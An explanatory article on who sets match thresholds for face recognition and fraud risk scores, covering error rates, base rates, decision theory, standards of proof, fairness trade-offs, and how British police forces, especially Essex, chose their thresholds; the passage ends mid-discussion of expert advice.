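# Who sets the match threshold when an AI score can lead to a police stop, a benefit cut or a detention

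## What is a match threshold, and what changes when it moves?

A match threshold is the score at or above which a computer system reports that it has found what its operators are looking for. Police forces use one when software compares the faces of passers-by with photographs of wanted people. Border agencies use one when they check a traveller's face against a database, and welfare agencies do much the same when a model scores benefit claims for likely fraud. The software produces a score, and somebody has to decide how high it must be before an officer stops a person or a caseworker opens an investigation. That decision affects how many people the agency stops or investigates by mistake, and how many of the people it is looking for it misses.

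Face recognition is the easiest place to see the mechanics, because testers have measured it in detail.

### From a face to a score

*Facial Recognition Technology* (National Academies, 2024) divides a face recognition algorithm into three parts. A detector finds the face in a photograph, then crops and shrinks it, often to 112 by 112 pixels, which is too coarse to show pores or single hairs. A feature extractor, now a neural network, turns those pixels into a list of numbers called a template. A comparator takes two templates and returns one number, the similarity score.

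The network learns from labelled photographs of tens of thousands of people or more. Training adjusts it until two pictures of the same person produce templates that are close together and pictures of different people produce templates that are far apart. If a template held only two numbers, each face would be a point on a sheet of paper, and you could measure the distance between two faces with a ruler. Real templates hold many more numbers, but the comparator still measures a distance or an angle, and by convention a higher score means a closer likeness.

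No two photographs of a face are identical. Light, expression, the tilt of the head and camera noise all change the template, so the system can't require a perfect match the way a password check does. A low score may mean that the photographs show two different people, or that they show the same person and one is out of focus.

A similarity score, however high, is not a likelihood, a probability or a percentage, according to the National Academies, because each developer uses its own scale. Many scales run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, but some run from 0 to 19,000 or from 2 to 3, and no standard governs them. The vendor Innovatrics uses a logarithmic scale, on which 30 corresponds to roughly one false acceptance in 1,000 comparisons and 50 to one in 100,000. The Court of Appeal nonetheless described the score as "a numerical value indicating the likelihood that the faces match" in *R (Bridges)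 v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020), a challenge to police use of live facial recognition.

British tests show that a threshold number conveys little on its own. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, tested NEC's software at its default threshold of 0.6. For *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory tested a rival product on the same street footage at a threshold of 55. Each system recognised 89% of the volunteers sent through the crowd, so 0.6 on one scale was roughly equivalent to 55 on the other. A third product, which the National Physical Laboratory tested in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), still returned a wrong face at a threshold of 0.7 in about a third of searches for people who were not in the database. POST, the UK Parliament's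 science and technology office, calls 0.6 an "accuracy threshold" in a 2026 briefing, an unfortunate phrase because 0.6 does not mean that the system is 60% accurate or that a match is 60% likely to be correct.

### The cut-off and the length of the list

A search compares one image with every image in a database and returns a ranked set of possible matches, called the candidate list. Two settings, the threshold and the length of this list, determine what the person at the screen sees.

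Patrick Grother, who runs face recognition tests at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), illustrates the difference in his slides with one search. The best match scores 3.142, the second 2.998, the third 1.626, and the eighth only 0.016. An examiner who reviews up to eight candidates looks at all of them, but with a threshold of 3.0 the examiner sees only the first, because the second falls 0.002 short.

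Which setting matters depends on the type of search. The FedID community's *Biometric Face Recognition* (2020), a primer by US specialists in identity systems, separates watchlist searches, which usually have a threshold, from attempts to identify an unknown face, which usually have none. Live facial recognition compares passers-by with a watchlist of people the system is looking for. Officers nearby have seconds to react, so they need few alerts. Retrospective facial recognition starts from a stored image, such as a blurred still from a shop camera. A detective has more time to review the results and may prefer a long list of possible matches to an empty one.

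With no threshold, the software returns a full list of faces whether or not the person is in the database, so every search for an absent person produces wrong candidates, and a human examiner must do all the sorting. According to the National Academies, the system owner usually sets the length of the list by policy, though an investigator occasionally sets it for a particular case, such as a serious crime.

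A fraud risk score works the same way. Suppose a model ranks 100,000 benefit claims by predicted fraud or error. The agency can investigate every claim that scores above 0.8, so that its caseload rises and falls with the scores. Or it can investigate the 1,000 highest-ranked claims, so that the caseload stays fixed and the effective threshold moves. Under the second rule, it investigates 1,000 claims even in a year with very little fraud. Police can often settle a doubtful face match by asking for identification, but the agency has to investigate a claim to show that it was sound, and it may never learn about the bad claims it left alone.

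### Two error rates and a crowd of 50,000

Two rates describe how a face search performs at a given threshold. The true positive identification rate (TPIR) is the share of searches for people who are in the database that return the right person. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is the share of searches for people who are not in the database that still return someone. In live use, the FPIR is the share of passers-by not on the watchlist who trigger an alert. *Terminology* (College of Policing, 2022) gives an example of each. If ten people on the watchlist walk past and the system correctly alerts on nine, the TPIR is 90%. If one person in every thousand who pass triggers an alert without being on the list, the FPIR is 0.1%.

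The first rate is hard to measure because nobody knows how many wanted people walked by unnoticed. Under the College of Policing's *Key performance metrics* (2022), forces therefore put their own officers or staff on a test watchlist, send them through the crowd, and count how many the system detects.

Raising the threshold lowers both the false alert rate and the true positive identification rate (TPIR), but the false alert rate falls faster. In the Corsight test, the National Physical Laboratory found that each 3.5-point increase roughly halved the false alerts, while raising the threshold from 45 to 63 lowered the TPIR from 94% to 83%.

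The effect of those percentages on a street depends on how many people pass the camera and how many of them are on the watchlist. In an invented example with round numbers, a camera scans 50,000 passers-by, of whom 20 are on the watchlist. (At the busiest of the five deployments behind the British tests, an estimated 38,000 people passed in eight hours on Oxford Street.) The force can choose between a lower threshold, setting A, and a higher one, setting B.

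| | Setting A | Setting B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TPIR | 90% | 75% |
| FPIR | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Correct alerts | 18 | 15 |
| People on the watchlist missed | 2 | 5 |
| False alerts | about 50 | about 5 |
| Precision | 26% | 75% |

Precision is the share of alerts that are correct. An officer who acts on every alert approaches the wrong person about three times in four at setting A and one time in four at setting B. Lowering the threshold from B to A adds 48 alerts, of which 3 are correct.

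An FPIR of 0.1% sounds tiny, and it sits right at the ceiling that the College of Policing suggests for most deployments. It swamps the correct alerts because the base rate is tinier still. The base rate is the share of all people checked who really are what the system is looking for, here 20 in 50,000, or 0.04%. The three quantities fit together like this:

precision = (TPIR × base rate) ÷ (TPIR × base rate + FPIR × (1 − base rate))

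Even with setting A and the same software, precision depends on how many people in the crowd are on the watchlist. If 200 of the 50,000 were on it, the system would raise 180 correct alerts and the same 50 or so false ones, and precision would rise to 78%. If only 2 were on it, precision would fall to between 3 and 4%. A police force that reports good precision at a site where many wanted people pass can't assume the same figure for a quiet high street.

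This is also why the figure "99% accurate" is not very informative. If every passer-by counts as one decision, the system at setting A gets 52 of 50,000 wrong (50 false alerts and 2 misses). That makes it 99.9% accurate, even though about three in four of its alerts are mistaken. If it were switched off, it would score higher, at 99.96%, because its only errors would be the 20 people it missed. "99% accurate" could instead mean that the TPIR is 99% and the FPIR is 1%. In that case, the same crowd would produce about 20 correct alerts and 500 false ones, a precision of about 4%.

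A third kind of headline figure covers only searches for people who are in the database. The National Academies report that leading algorithms return the right entry in 99.9% of searches of a database of 12 million police mugshots. That result comes from mostly good photographs of cooperative subjects, and it doesn't show what happens when the person in the photograph isn't in the database. The FedID community advises policymakers that the question "How accurate is it?" can't be answered with a single number, and that either error rate without the other gives no insight into performance.

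### Bigger crowds, longer watchlists

False alerts increase with the number of people scanned. At a false positive identification rate (FPIR) of 0.1%, 50,000 unlisted passers-by produce about 50 false alerts and 100,000 produce about 100.

The watchlist matters because the system usually compares each passer-by with every image on it, and each comparison is another chance of a spurious match. In NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* the model runs as follows. Let f be the probability that one comparison of two different people scores above the threshold, and N the number of images. A passer-by escapes a false alert only if all N comparisons stay below the threshold, so

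FPIR = 1 − (1 − f)^N, which is close to N × f when f is very small.

For setting A with a watchlist of 10,000 images, this formula gives an f of one in ten million, which is extremely good for a comparator. Checking 50,000 people against 10,000 images takes 500 million comparisons, so that rate still produces 50 false alerts. Doubling the watchlist doubles the false alerts, even if the threshold stays the same.

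The National Physical Laboratory uses the same proportionality to estimate Corsight's false alerts at one in 57,000 passers-by for a watchlist of 1,800 images and one in 5,700 for a watchlist of 18,000. It scaled both figures down from a rate measured against 180,000 images, so they do not test the rule. NIST notes exceptions to the rule: a significant minority of algorithms do not search by one-to-one comparisons, and some of these hold the FPIR constant as the database grows. The College of Policing tells forces that crowd size greatly affects the number of false alerts and that watchlist size does so "to a lesser extent". With ordinary algorithms, doubling either has the same effect, so this guidance fits the exceptions better.

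An owner who wants to keep the FPIR steady as a database grows can raise the threshold, and according to the National Academies a small rise is normally enough. The highest score among strangers rises slowly as the database grows, much as the tallest person in a group of 10,000 is only a little taller than the tallest in a group of 1,000. Identical twins are an exception, because they match each other at almost any usable threshold. Whoever adds names to a watchlist without revisiting the threshold is usually, in effect, also deciding that the system will flag more strangers.

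### From a score to a stop

After a system produces a similarity score, several people make choices before the state takes coercive action, such as a stop, an arrest or a suspension of benefits. Live facial recognition in Britain illustrates the whole process.

Manufacturers generally suggest a match threshold, as the Court of Appeal recorded, and most systems let the customer change it to any value. If the customer doesn't change it, the manufacturer's threshold applies.

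A police force's choice of system may matter more than any later adjustment to the threshold, because the algorithm determines which combinations of true positive identification rate (TPIR) and false positive identification rate (FPIR) are available, and the threshold only selects one of them. The College of Policing advises forces to check a system's expected accuracy before buying it, with NIST's public tests as a starting point, and to measure accuracy on their own realistic data. A force that later switches algorithms has to generate new templates and find a new threshold, because different algorithms use different scoring scales.

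Under the College's guidance, a senior responsible officer decides how many false alerts are acceptable for the force's purposes. A separate authorising officer, usually a superintendent or above, approves each deployment in a record that gives the location, the watchlist and the reasons for both.

During a deployment, an operator compares the two images behind each alert. The Court of Appeal found that in South Wales, nothing further happened if the operator did not believe the images showed the same person. If the operator did, nearby officers might approach the person. Under the College's guidance, the engagement officer on the street makes the final decision whether to approach. The approach can lead to a conversation, a search or an arrest.

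On 21 December 2017, South Wales Police ran the system for eight hours on a shopping street in Cardiff, with 919 people on its watchlists. It produced ten possible matches. Two were wrong, and officers did not intervene in one of those cases. The eight correct matches led to two arrests.

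## Why is choosing a threshold a value choice?

How sure an agency should be before acting against someone depends on how bad it is to act against the wrong person and to miss the right one. No accuracy test can measure how bad those mistakes are. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, shows where this value judgement enters the choice of threshold.

### The expected-cost rule

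Let p be the probability that a flagged person is the one the agency is looking for. Let C_false be the harm from acting against the wrong person, such as a night in a cell, and C_miss the harm from leaving the right person alone, such as a crime that an arrest would have prevented. Assume for now that correct decisions do no harm.

An agency that acts is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. An agency that holds back has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Acting is cheaper when

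(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_miss,

which rearranges to

p > C_false ÷ (C_false + C_miss).

The right threshold depends only on how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally bad, the agency should act whenever p is above one half. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad, it should act whenever p is above about 0.1%.

The best-known ratio comes from the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a false conviction is ten times as bad as a false acquittal, a court should convict when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, traces this calculation to the 1960s and notes that other writers favoured quite different ratios. Voltaire would rather acquit two guilty people than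 condemn one innocent person, which gives a threshold of about 67%. Benjamin Franklin would let a hundred guilty people go free, which raises it to about 99%.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* explains that the numbers of false acquittals and false convictions depend on who comes to trial, so a 0.91 threshold doesn't necessarily produce ten of the first for every one of the second. Suppose a court with this threshold tries 100 defendants who are each 99% likely to be guilty and 100 who are each 1% likely. It convicts the first hundred, acquits the rest, and should expect about one mistake of each kind.

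Correct decisions have consequences too, and counting them can change the threshold substantially. C_false then becomes the difference in value between convicting an innocent person and acquitting them, and C_miss the difference between acquitting a guilty person and convicting them. In one proposal that Jellema describes, a false conviction scores −10, a false acquittal −1, a correct conviction +1 and a correct acquittal 0. C_false is then 10 and C_miss is 2, so the threshold drops from 91% to 83%. Other writers who accept Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio arrive at thresholds between 55% and 95%.

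The consequences of an error can also differ from case to case within one system. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives the example of a bank that screens card payments. Stopping a fraudulent payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing an honest one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving an honest payment earns 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses the full amount. With those figures, the bank should refuse a $1,000 payment once the probability of fraud passes about 4%, but a $50 payment only once it passes about 23%.

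A police force or a psychiatric hospital can't look up most of these numbers in its accounts, as a bank can, and the people involved disagree widely about them. Jellema reports a study that asked former mental patients and psychiatrists to compare restraining a patient needlessly with failing to restrain one who needed it. The median former patient thought one needless restraint was as bad as 141 failures to restrain, while the median psychiatrist thought one failure was as bad as seven needless restraints. Under the rule, those answers give thresholds of 99% and 12.5% for the same decision. When researchers asked judges how likely violence must be to justify a short involuntary commitment, their answers ranged from 1% to 56%.

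### What a choice of setting implies

The rule needs p, and p depends on the base rate as well as on the evidence. The link is easiest to see in odds. Start with the odds that a random passer-by is on the watchlist, then multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the person is on the list than if they aren't. The result is the odds after seeing the evidence. The expected-cost rule becomes

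likelihood ratio × prior odds > C_false ÷ C_miss.

In the invented crowd of 50,000, 20 people are on the watchlist, a base rate of 1 in 2,500. If a wrongful stop is as bad as a missed match, the evidence must favour a match by about 2,500 to 1 before an officer should act. Under Blackstone's ratio, a wrongful stop is ten times as bad, so the evidence must favour a match by about 25,000 to 1.

For an alert, the likelihood ratio is the true positive identification rate (TPIR) divided by the false positive identification rate (FPIR). At the lower threshold, setting A, that is 90% ÷ 0.1%, or 900. At the higher one, setting B, it is 75% ÷ 0.01%, or 7,500. Even when the evidence favours guilt by 900 to 1, an officer in this crowd faces the wrong person about three times in four. Kaplow (2024), who restates legal tests as likelihood ratios, separates the ratio from the probability that the accusation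 is true.

Moving from B to A finds 3 more people and adds 45 false alerts, or 15 for each extra person found. A force that prefers A is acting as if missing someone on the list were at least 15 times as bad as a false alert, whether or not anyone there has thought about it that way. That reverses Blackstone's 10-to-1 ratio and exceeds it. The choice may still be defensible, since a false alert might lead to a two-minute conversation and the person missed might be a murderer. A force may also argue that an alert is only a lead for officers to check, which does lower C_false if the check works.

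Switching the camera off is also an option. Compared with that, setting B finds 15 people but also produces 5 false alerts. So B is the best of the three for anyone who thinks a miss is between a third as bad and 15 times as bad as a false alert. That range is wide enough that many people who disagree about policing could probably settle on B. At Blackstone's ratio, the best choice is to leave the camera off, though he was writing about punishment, and a stop in the street is a much smaller harm than a wrongful conviction.

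Keeping a default threshold is also a choice about how bad each kind of error is. The widely used machine learning library scikit-learn sorts cases into two classes at a predicted probability of 0.5 by default, and its documentation warns that this is most likely not optimal for the task. Under the expected-cost rule, 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally bad.

### Could the experts just report the probability?

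Philosophers of science debated this question about laboratory research in the 1950s. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want a lot of confidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, and much less that a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner thought scientists should make these judgements openly, because otherwise they would make them "intuitively, unconsciously, haphazardly".

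Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses instead of accepting them, and let other people decide what to do. His example is a batch of polio vaccine that may contain live virus. A doctor about to inoculate a child needs more confidence in the batch than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey. If the scientist declares the batch safe or unsafe, the standard will be wrong for at least one of them, whereas a probability lets each apply their own.

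Rudner had anticipated this. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 must accept the hypothesis that it is 0.8, which raises the same problem. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept that hypothesis either, but he conceded that his view faced great, perhaps fatal, difficulties.

One argument for reporting a probability is that a small error in it will rarely change what anyone does, whereas a flat "safe" can be badly wrong for one of the people relying on it.

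*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas, 2000) raises a harder problem for Jeffrey, which is that scientists weigh errors long before they have a result to report. When toxicologists test whether dioxin causes cancer in laboratory animals, they choose a level of statistical significance. A stricter level produces fewer false alarms but misses more real harms. Officials who read the finished study can't weigh the risks the researchers took along the way, because they never see them. A developer who sets a face detector to discard blurred faces makes the same kind of choice, and the officer on the street never learns which faces were discarded.

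Jeffrey's division of labour also requires the system to report a probability, and many don't. If a system reports only "match" or "no match", somebody has already decided for the officer whether to accept the hypothesis. Using one threshold for a watchlist that mixes murder suspects with people who skipped a court date recreates the conflict between the child and the monkey, because the consequences of a mistake differ between the two groups.

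A similarity score is more informative, but it isn't a probability either. To turn it into one, somebody has to measure how often two photographs of different people, and two of the same person, reach that score on realistic images, then combine those rates with the local base rate, which the vendor usually doesn't know. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that face recognition software put a Mr Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles from the crime, on a list of possible matches, and that a Florida officer treated this as a near-certain identification without any of these steps.

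Even a score that looks like a probability can mislead. Suppose a developer trains a fraud model on equal numbers of fraudulent and honest claims, and the model gives a new claim a 90% chance of fraud. If only 1 claim in 100 is really fraudulent, the correct figure is about 8%. Elkan proves a formula for this correction, which holds if only the base rate has changed.

Labels such as "high risk" are worse because they contain a threshold that the reader can't see. Jellema cites the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, which is calibrated to treat underestimating someone's risk as a more serious error than overestimating it. A court that reads "high risk" adopts that preference, perhaps without knowing it. He also reports a remedy close to what Jeffrey wanted, in which the expert says only that the person's score resembles those of a group in earlier research, and what percentage of that group offended.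 An agency with good records could do the same for benefit claims.

Jeffrey thought scientists should not be the ones to weigh the errors, though he never denied that somebody must do so before acting. His advice seems right where a system can report reliable probabilities, and the decision then belongs to whoever has the authority to act.

### Why courts avoid numbers

Courts have used thresholds, called standards of proof, for centuries. US law has several, ranked by how strong the proof must be, and scholars have suggested a number for most of them.

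| Standard | Typical use | Suggested probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasonable suspicion | Brief detention, pat-down search | No agreed figure |
| Probable cause | Arrest, search | Disputed |
| Preponderance of the evidence | Civil claim | Above 50% |
| Clear and convincing evidence | Involuntary commitment to hospital | About 75–80% |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | Criminal conviction | About 90–99% |

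The order of these standards fits the expected-cost rule. A brief detention harms an innocent person less than a prison sentence does, so the police need less certainty for it. The lower standards matter most for face recognition, and they are also the vaguest. The Alameda County District Attorney's Office (2008) describes reasonable suspicion as "probable cause lite", which doesn't help anyone choose a match threshold.

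In the US Supreme Court's *Maryland v. Pringle* (2003), police had stopped a car and found cocaine behind the back-seat armrest. None of the three men inside admitted owning it, so the officer arrested them all. If only one had been guilty and nothing singled him out, each arrest would have had a one-in-three chance of being right. Without calculating such odds, the Court held unanimously that an officer could reasonably infer that any or all of the three knew about the drugs. It said probable cause is incapable of "quantification into percentages" because it depends on all the circumstances.

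Judge Danny Boggs is an exception. *Judge Boggs and Probable Cause*, a post on a law blog, quotes a concurrence in which he put the threshold for a search at roughly a 5 to 10% chance of finding evidence. An average alert at setting A would easily meet that threshold but would fall short of a 50% one.

There are serious arguments for leaving the number out. Kerr argues in *Why Courts Should Not Quantify Probable Cause* that a figure would make judges' decisions less accurate. The legal scholar Laurence Tribe worried that jurors given a formula would come to see their role as mechanical and stop bringing their humanity to it. It is also unclear whether a high probability is enough to justify a conviction. Suppose 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one didn't take part. Each prisoner is 99% likely to be guilty, yet most people would object to convicting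 one picked at random. The courts' resistance to statistics has limits, though. Some US appeal courts have held that a DNA match from a database search can support a conviction without other evidence.

These arguments work best when the evidence is an officer's impression of a scene. Goldberg points out in *Getting Beyond Intuition in the Probable Cause Inquiry* that police increasingly replace their own observations with test results, from drug-sniffing dogs to face recognition. Software needs a numerical cut-off to run. If judges decline to say what probability justifies an arrest, they have nothing to compare the software's error rate with, and whoever configures the system picks a number without their guidance.

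### One threshold, different groups

It also matters who the errors harm. A single threshold can produce different error rates for two groups, even when a risk score is equally reliable for both.

Suppose a model checks two groups of 1,000 benefit claims, with 200 wrong claims in the first group and 100 in the second. In each group, it catches 75% of the wrong claims, and 75% of its flags are correct.

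| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong claims | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 150 | 75 |
| False flags | 50 | 25 |
| Sound claims | 800 | 900 |
| Share of sound claims flagged | 6.3% | 2.8% |

An honest claimant in Group 1 is more than twice as likely to face an investigation as one in Group 2. The agency could flag more people in Group 2 until the last row matched, but then only 57% of Group 2's flags would be correct. No adjustment can make all the rows match, because the base rate, the precision and the share of wrong claims caught together determine the share of sound claims flagged.

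Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved this for tools that predict reoffending. The background was a dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that US courts use. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white defendants to receive a high score. The developer had replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups had different recorded rates of reoffending.

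Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about scores before anyone applies a threshold. They considered three fairness conditions. A 30% score should mean a 30% risk in every group. The average score among people who go on to reoffend should be the same in every group, and so should the average among people who don't. Scores can meet all three conditions only if the groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

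An agency therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters most. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) defends applying one risk threshold to everyone. People with the same risk then get the same treatment, and differences in error rates between groups may only reflect how risk is distributed within each group. Under the expected-cost rule, this means the agency gives a mistake the same weight whoever suffers it.

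That is persuasive only if the risk estimates are accurate. If past investigators concentrated on one group, they will have found more wrong claims in that group, and a model trained on their records will overstate its risk.

The defence also doesn't apply to a single similarity threshold in face recognition, because a similarity score doesn't measure risk. Suppose that at setting B the software falsely matches strangers in one group ten times as often as in another, with the same base rate and TPIR in both. An alert then has a likelihood ratio of 7,500 in the group with fewer false matches and 750 in the group with more, so 75% of alerts are correct in the former and 23% in the latter. Officers who apply the same threshold to everyone would be stopping members of the group with more false matches on much weaker evidence. Treating equal risks equally would require different similarity thresholds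 for the two groups, or a better algorithm.

### When the choice is technical

Some of these decisions do belong to engineers. Suppose a rival product finds 90% of the people on the watchlist with an FPIR of 0.01%. In the crowd of 50,000, it would find as many people as setting A and raise as few false alerts as setting B. It would be better than both settings, whatever weight someone gives to the two errors. Decision theorists call settings A and B dominated, and a buyer can discard them without settling any question of values. Douglas makes the same point about experiments, where reducing both kinds of error takes a better test.

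Experts can also catch mistakes in how people state their values. Elkan found one in a widely used set of loan data, which lists a bank's cost as 1 for refusing a good customer and 0 for refusing a bad one. The two costs should be equal, because the bank ends up with the same money either way. The compilers had counted lost profit as a cost in one place but used a different baseline elsewhere.

But one product is clearly better than another only if it is better on every measure that matters. A product can have lower rates of both kinds of error across the whole crowd and still raise more false alerts for one group within it. The buyer must then still weigh one person's mistaken stop against another's.

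## Who sets the threshold for live facial recognition in Britain?

Each police force in England and Wales sets its own threshold for live facial recognition. The College of Policing, which writes professional guidance for those forces, lets each force's senior responsible officer decide what level of false alerts is acceptable and suggests only a ceiling of 0.1%. It bases that figure on "operational experience to date" and doesn't explain how it weighed a mistaken stop against a missed suspect. It also warns forces and vendors not to focus too closely on the share of wanted people the system finds, because this can produce more false alerts than officers can manage.

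The ceiling of one false alert per 1,000 people leaves forces a lot of room to choose a threshold. Essex Police scanned 2,586,230 faces in 76 deployments using software from the Israeli firm Corsight, according to *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026), the force's own review of how the technology affects different groups. The ceiling would have allowed nearly 2,600 false alerts, and Essex recorded four. (The force's website gives a total of 108,000 faces for the same 76 deployments, which is hard to reconcile with the 383,000 it had already reported in 2025.) The National Physical Laboratory expects Corsight's software to raise one false alert per 8,300 passers-by with 1,800 images on the watchlist, even at a threshold of 45. A force with a watchlist of that size can set the threshold at 45, 55 or 63 and still comply with the guidance.

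Officers inside the force set the threshold. Under the procedure that Essex Police (2026) published in April, the senior responsible officer has adopted the one-in-1,000 limit, and the authorising officer records a minimum threshold for each deployment. That minimum should ordinarily be at or above the level at which no bias has been detected in the system. The authorising officer may go lower if the intelligence supports it, but must record the full reasons. They must also consult a chief officer, who can veto a deployment but doesn't authorise it. In an urgent case, an inspector can authorise the deployment and a superintendent reviews it afterwards. The procedure also allows a single watchlist image to have its own threshold, which the operator may have to adjust during the deployment.

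### The test behind 0.6 and 0.64

The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use software from NEC. The Met won Home Office funding in August 2021 to study the software's accuracy and fairness in the field. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) tested it and measured an 89% recognition rate at a match threshold of 0.6.

The laboratory also compared false alerts across ethnic groups at several settings. At 0.60 and 0.62, the differences were not statistically significant, and at 0.64 there were no false alerts. At 0.58 and 0.56, the differences were significant, with more Black people than white or Asian people falsely matched. Anyone who wanted to say that the system treated groups equally therefore had a reason to set the threshold no lower than 0.6.

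The Met used a threshold of 0.6 until July 2024, then raised it to 0.64, the setting at which the laboratory had seen no false alerts. The increase can only have lowered the share of wanted people the cameras find. The Met's lead for facial recognition has suggested that an emergency might justify a lower setting. The expected-cost rule supports this, since missing someone does more harm if that person is on the way to attack a crowd. But if an officer lowered the setting below 0.6, the extra false alerts from this software would fall disproportionately on Black passers-by.

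Essex Police at first borrowed the London figure. In an impact assessment that became public in 2025, the force said it would set its threshold "at 0.6 or above" to equalise false alerts between groups. The campaign group Big Brother Watch pointed out that the figure came from the test of NEC's software, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause*. Essex was using Corsight's software, which uses a different scale, and was running it at 55 (0.55 in the notation Essex sometimes uses), below the minimum in its own assessment.

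### How Essex arrived at 55

Essex Police tested the Corsight system on its own officers over two days in July 2024. Jennings, a detective superintendent who is also listed as an authorising officer, writes that the results indicated the software was safe at a threshold of 45, where the test produced no false positives. The force still set the threshold at 55 for all deployments, on the grounds that further testing would help. The extra ten points look like a safety margin, though he doesn't explain why he considers that the right size.

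The first known mistake came on 19 October 2024 in Southend. The cameras scanned 39,401 faces against a watchlist of 1,322 people and raised five alerts, which led to three arrests and one approach to the wrong person. Somebody had uploaded a thumbnail of the wanted person's photograph instead of the original. Officers then replayed the day's footage at a threshold of 40. The system raised the same five alerts and four new ones, which all appeared, though not conclusively, to be people on the watchlist. If they were, the threshold of 55 used that day had caught only half of the listed people found at 40.

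Three more false alerts followed in nine days in August 2025. On the 18th, the watchlist image was a tiny file that the system should have rejected. On the 23rd, the image was of reasonable quality and the match scored 55.19, just above the threshold. On the 26th, officers stopped someone who closely resembled a high-risk missing child whose photograph was in profile, and the match scored 75.46. A slightly higher threshold would have prevented the error on the 23rd, but none of the settings Essex was considering would have prevented the one on the 26th. On its website, the force attributes all four of its false alerts to poor-quality images, but the profile photograph was more than twice the recommended file size.

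Essex stopped using the system on 26 August. Jennings writes that it did so to analyse the false alerts. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition*, a separate account of how the force tested the software and chose the threshold, says it stopped after receiving a critical study from the University of Cambridge. Both accounts may be true, since Jennings also lists the pause among the responses to the study. The public learned of the pause the following March, from an audit by the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator.

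### Two studies of the same software

In the Cambridge study, 188 actors walked past working police cameras in Chelmsford. At the threshold of 55, the system correctly identified 50.7% of those on the watchlist. It recognised men more often than women, and Black participants more often than white ones. If 100 Black and 100 white people on the list had walked past, it would have identified about ten more Black people than white people. Matt Bland, one of the researchers, told reporters that a Black offender passing the cameras was therefore more likely to be identified, which he said "warrants further investigation". The researchers suggested lowering the threshold.

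False matches were rare, but Wilding and Booth report in *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* that four of the six people misidentified were Black, while Black people made up a quarter of the sample. If false matches had been equally likely for everyone, at least four of the six would have been Black about 4% of the time. This result is suggestive, but six is a very small number of cases.

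The National Physical Laboratory then ran Corsight's software on the street footage it had collected for the NEC test, and got the 89% already mentioned. That is 38 percentage points higher than the 51% at the same threshold. The laboratory's test was easier in at least one important way, because its watchlist photographs of the volunteers were custody-style portraits taken the same day, whereas a real watchlist may contain pictures that are years old. Filming also took place on bright summer days, and the organisers had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones as they approached the camera. These conditions probably explain some of the gap, but I would be surprised if they explained all of it.

 

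The laboratory found the same ranking as Cambridge, with Black men recognised most often (94%) and white men least often (86%), but the difference was not statistically significant. At a threshold of 55, with 180,000 images on the watchlist, the system raised seven false alerts involving three people, two of them Black and one Asian. That is too few to establish or rule out a difference between groups. At 50, there were 21 false alerts and the difference became significant. Black women triggered a false alert on 2.67% of their walks past the camera, while white volunteers triggered none.

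The laboratory called the system equitable at 55, but its criteria contain a value judgement. It accepts a statistically significant difference between groups if the consequences are negligible, which it tests by checking whether the false alert rate for the worst-affected group is below the College's limit of one in 1,000. With a watchlist of 1,800 images and a threshold of 45, the expected rate is about one false alert per 2,000 Black women and one per 83,000 white people. The laboratory rates this fortyfold difference equitable because both rates are below the limit. It is therefore using a limit that the College drew from operational experience to decide how much racial disparity is acceptable.

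Lowering the threshold would make recognition rates more equal but false alerts less equal. In the laboratory's data, moving from 55 to 45 narrows the recognition gap between Black and white men from about 8 percentage points to 5, because the system recognises more people in every group. It also adds false alerts, nearly all of them for Black and Asian people. Cambridge's recommendation therefore makes sense if the main concern is unequal recognition, but the laboratory's data gives reason for caution if the main concern is unequal false alerts.

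The make-up of the watchlist can also affect which groups trigger false alerts. The laboratory's list was about one third white, one third Black and one third Asian. Essex doesn't routinely record the ethnicity of the people on its lists, so it can't easily tell how closely its deployments resemble the test.

### The advice on 51

Essex took the conflicting results to its data ethics committee, an independent advisory body. According to ecda's *Data Ethics Committee minutes* (2025), the members told the force not to ignore either study and suggested that it bring the two research teams together to work out why their results differed. They also recommended regular testing suited to the people of Essex, but they didn't recommend a threshold.

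The force also asked Professor Paul Taylor, the Police Chief Scientific Adviser, whose office had helped to commission the laboratory's test. According to Essex Police, he said the threshold should not go below 50 without an exceptional operational need. He also said the results didn't support going above 55, because of the risk of missing dangerous offenders. The threshold could go down to 51, but a 1.7% gain in identifications was "not necessarily worth" a 0.23% increase in false alarms.

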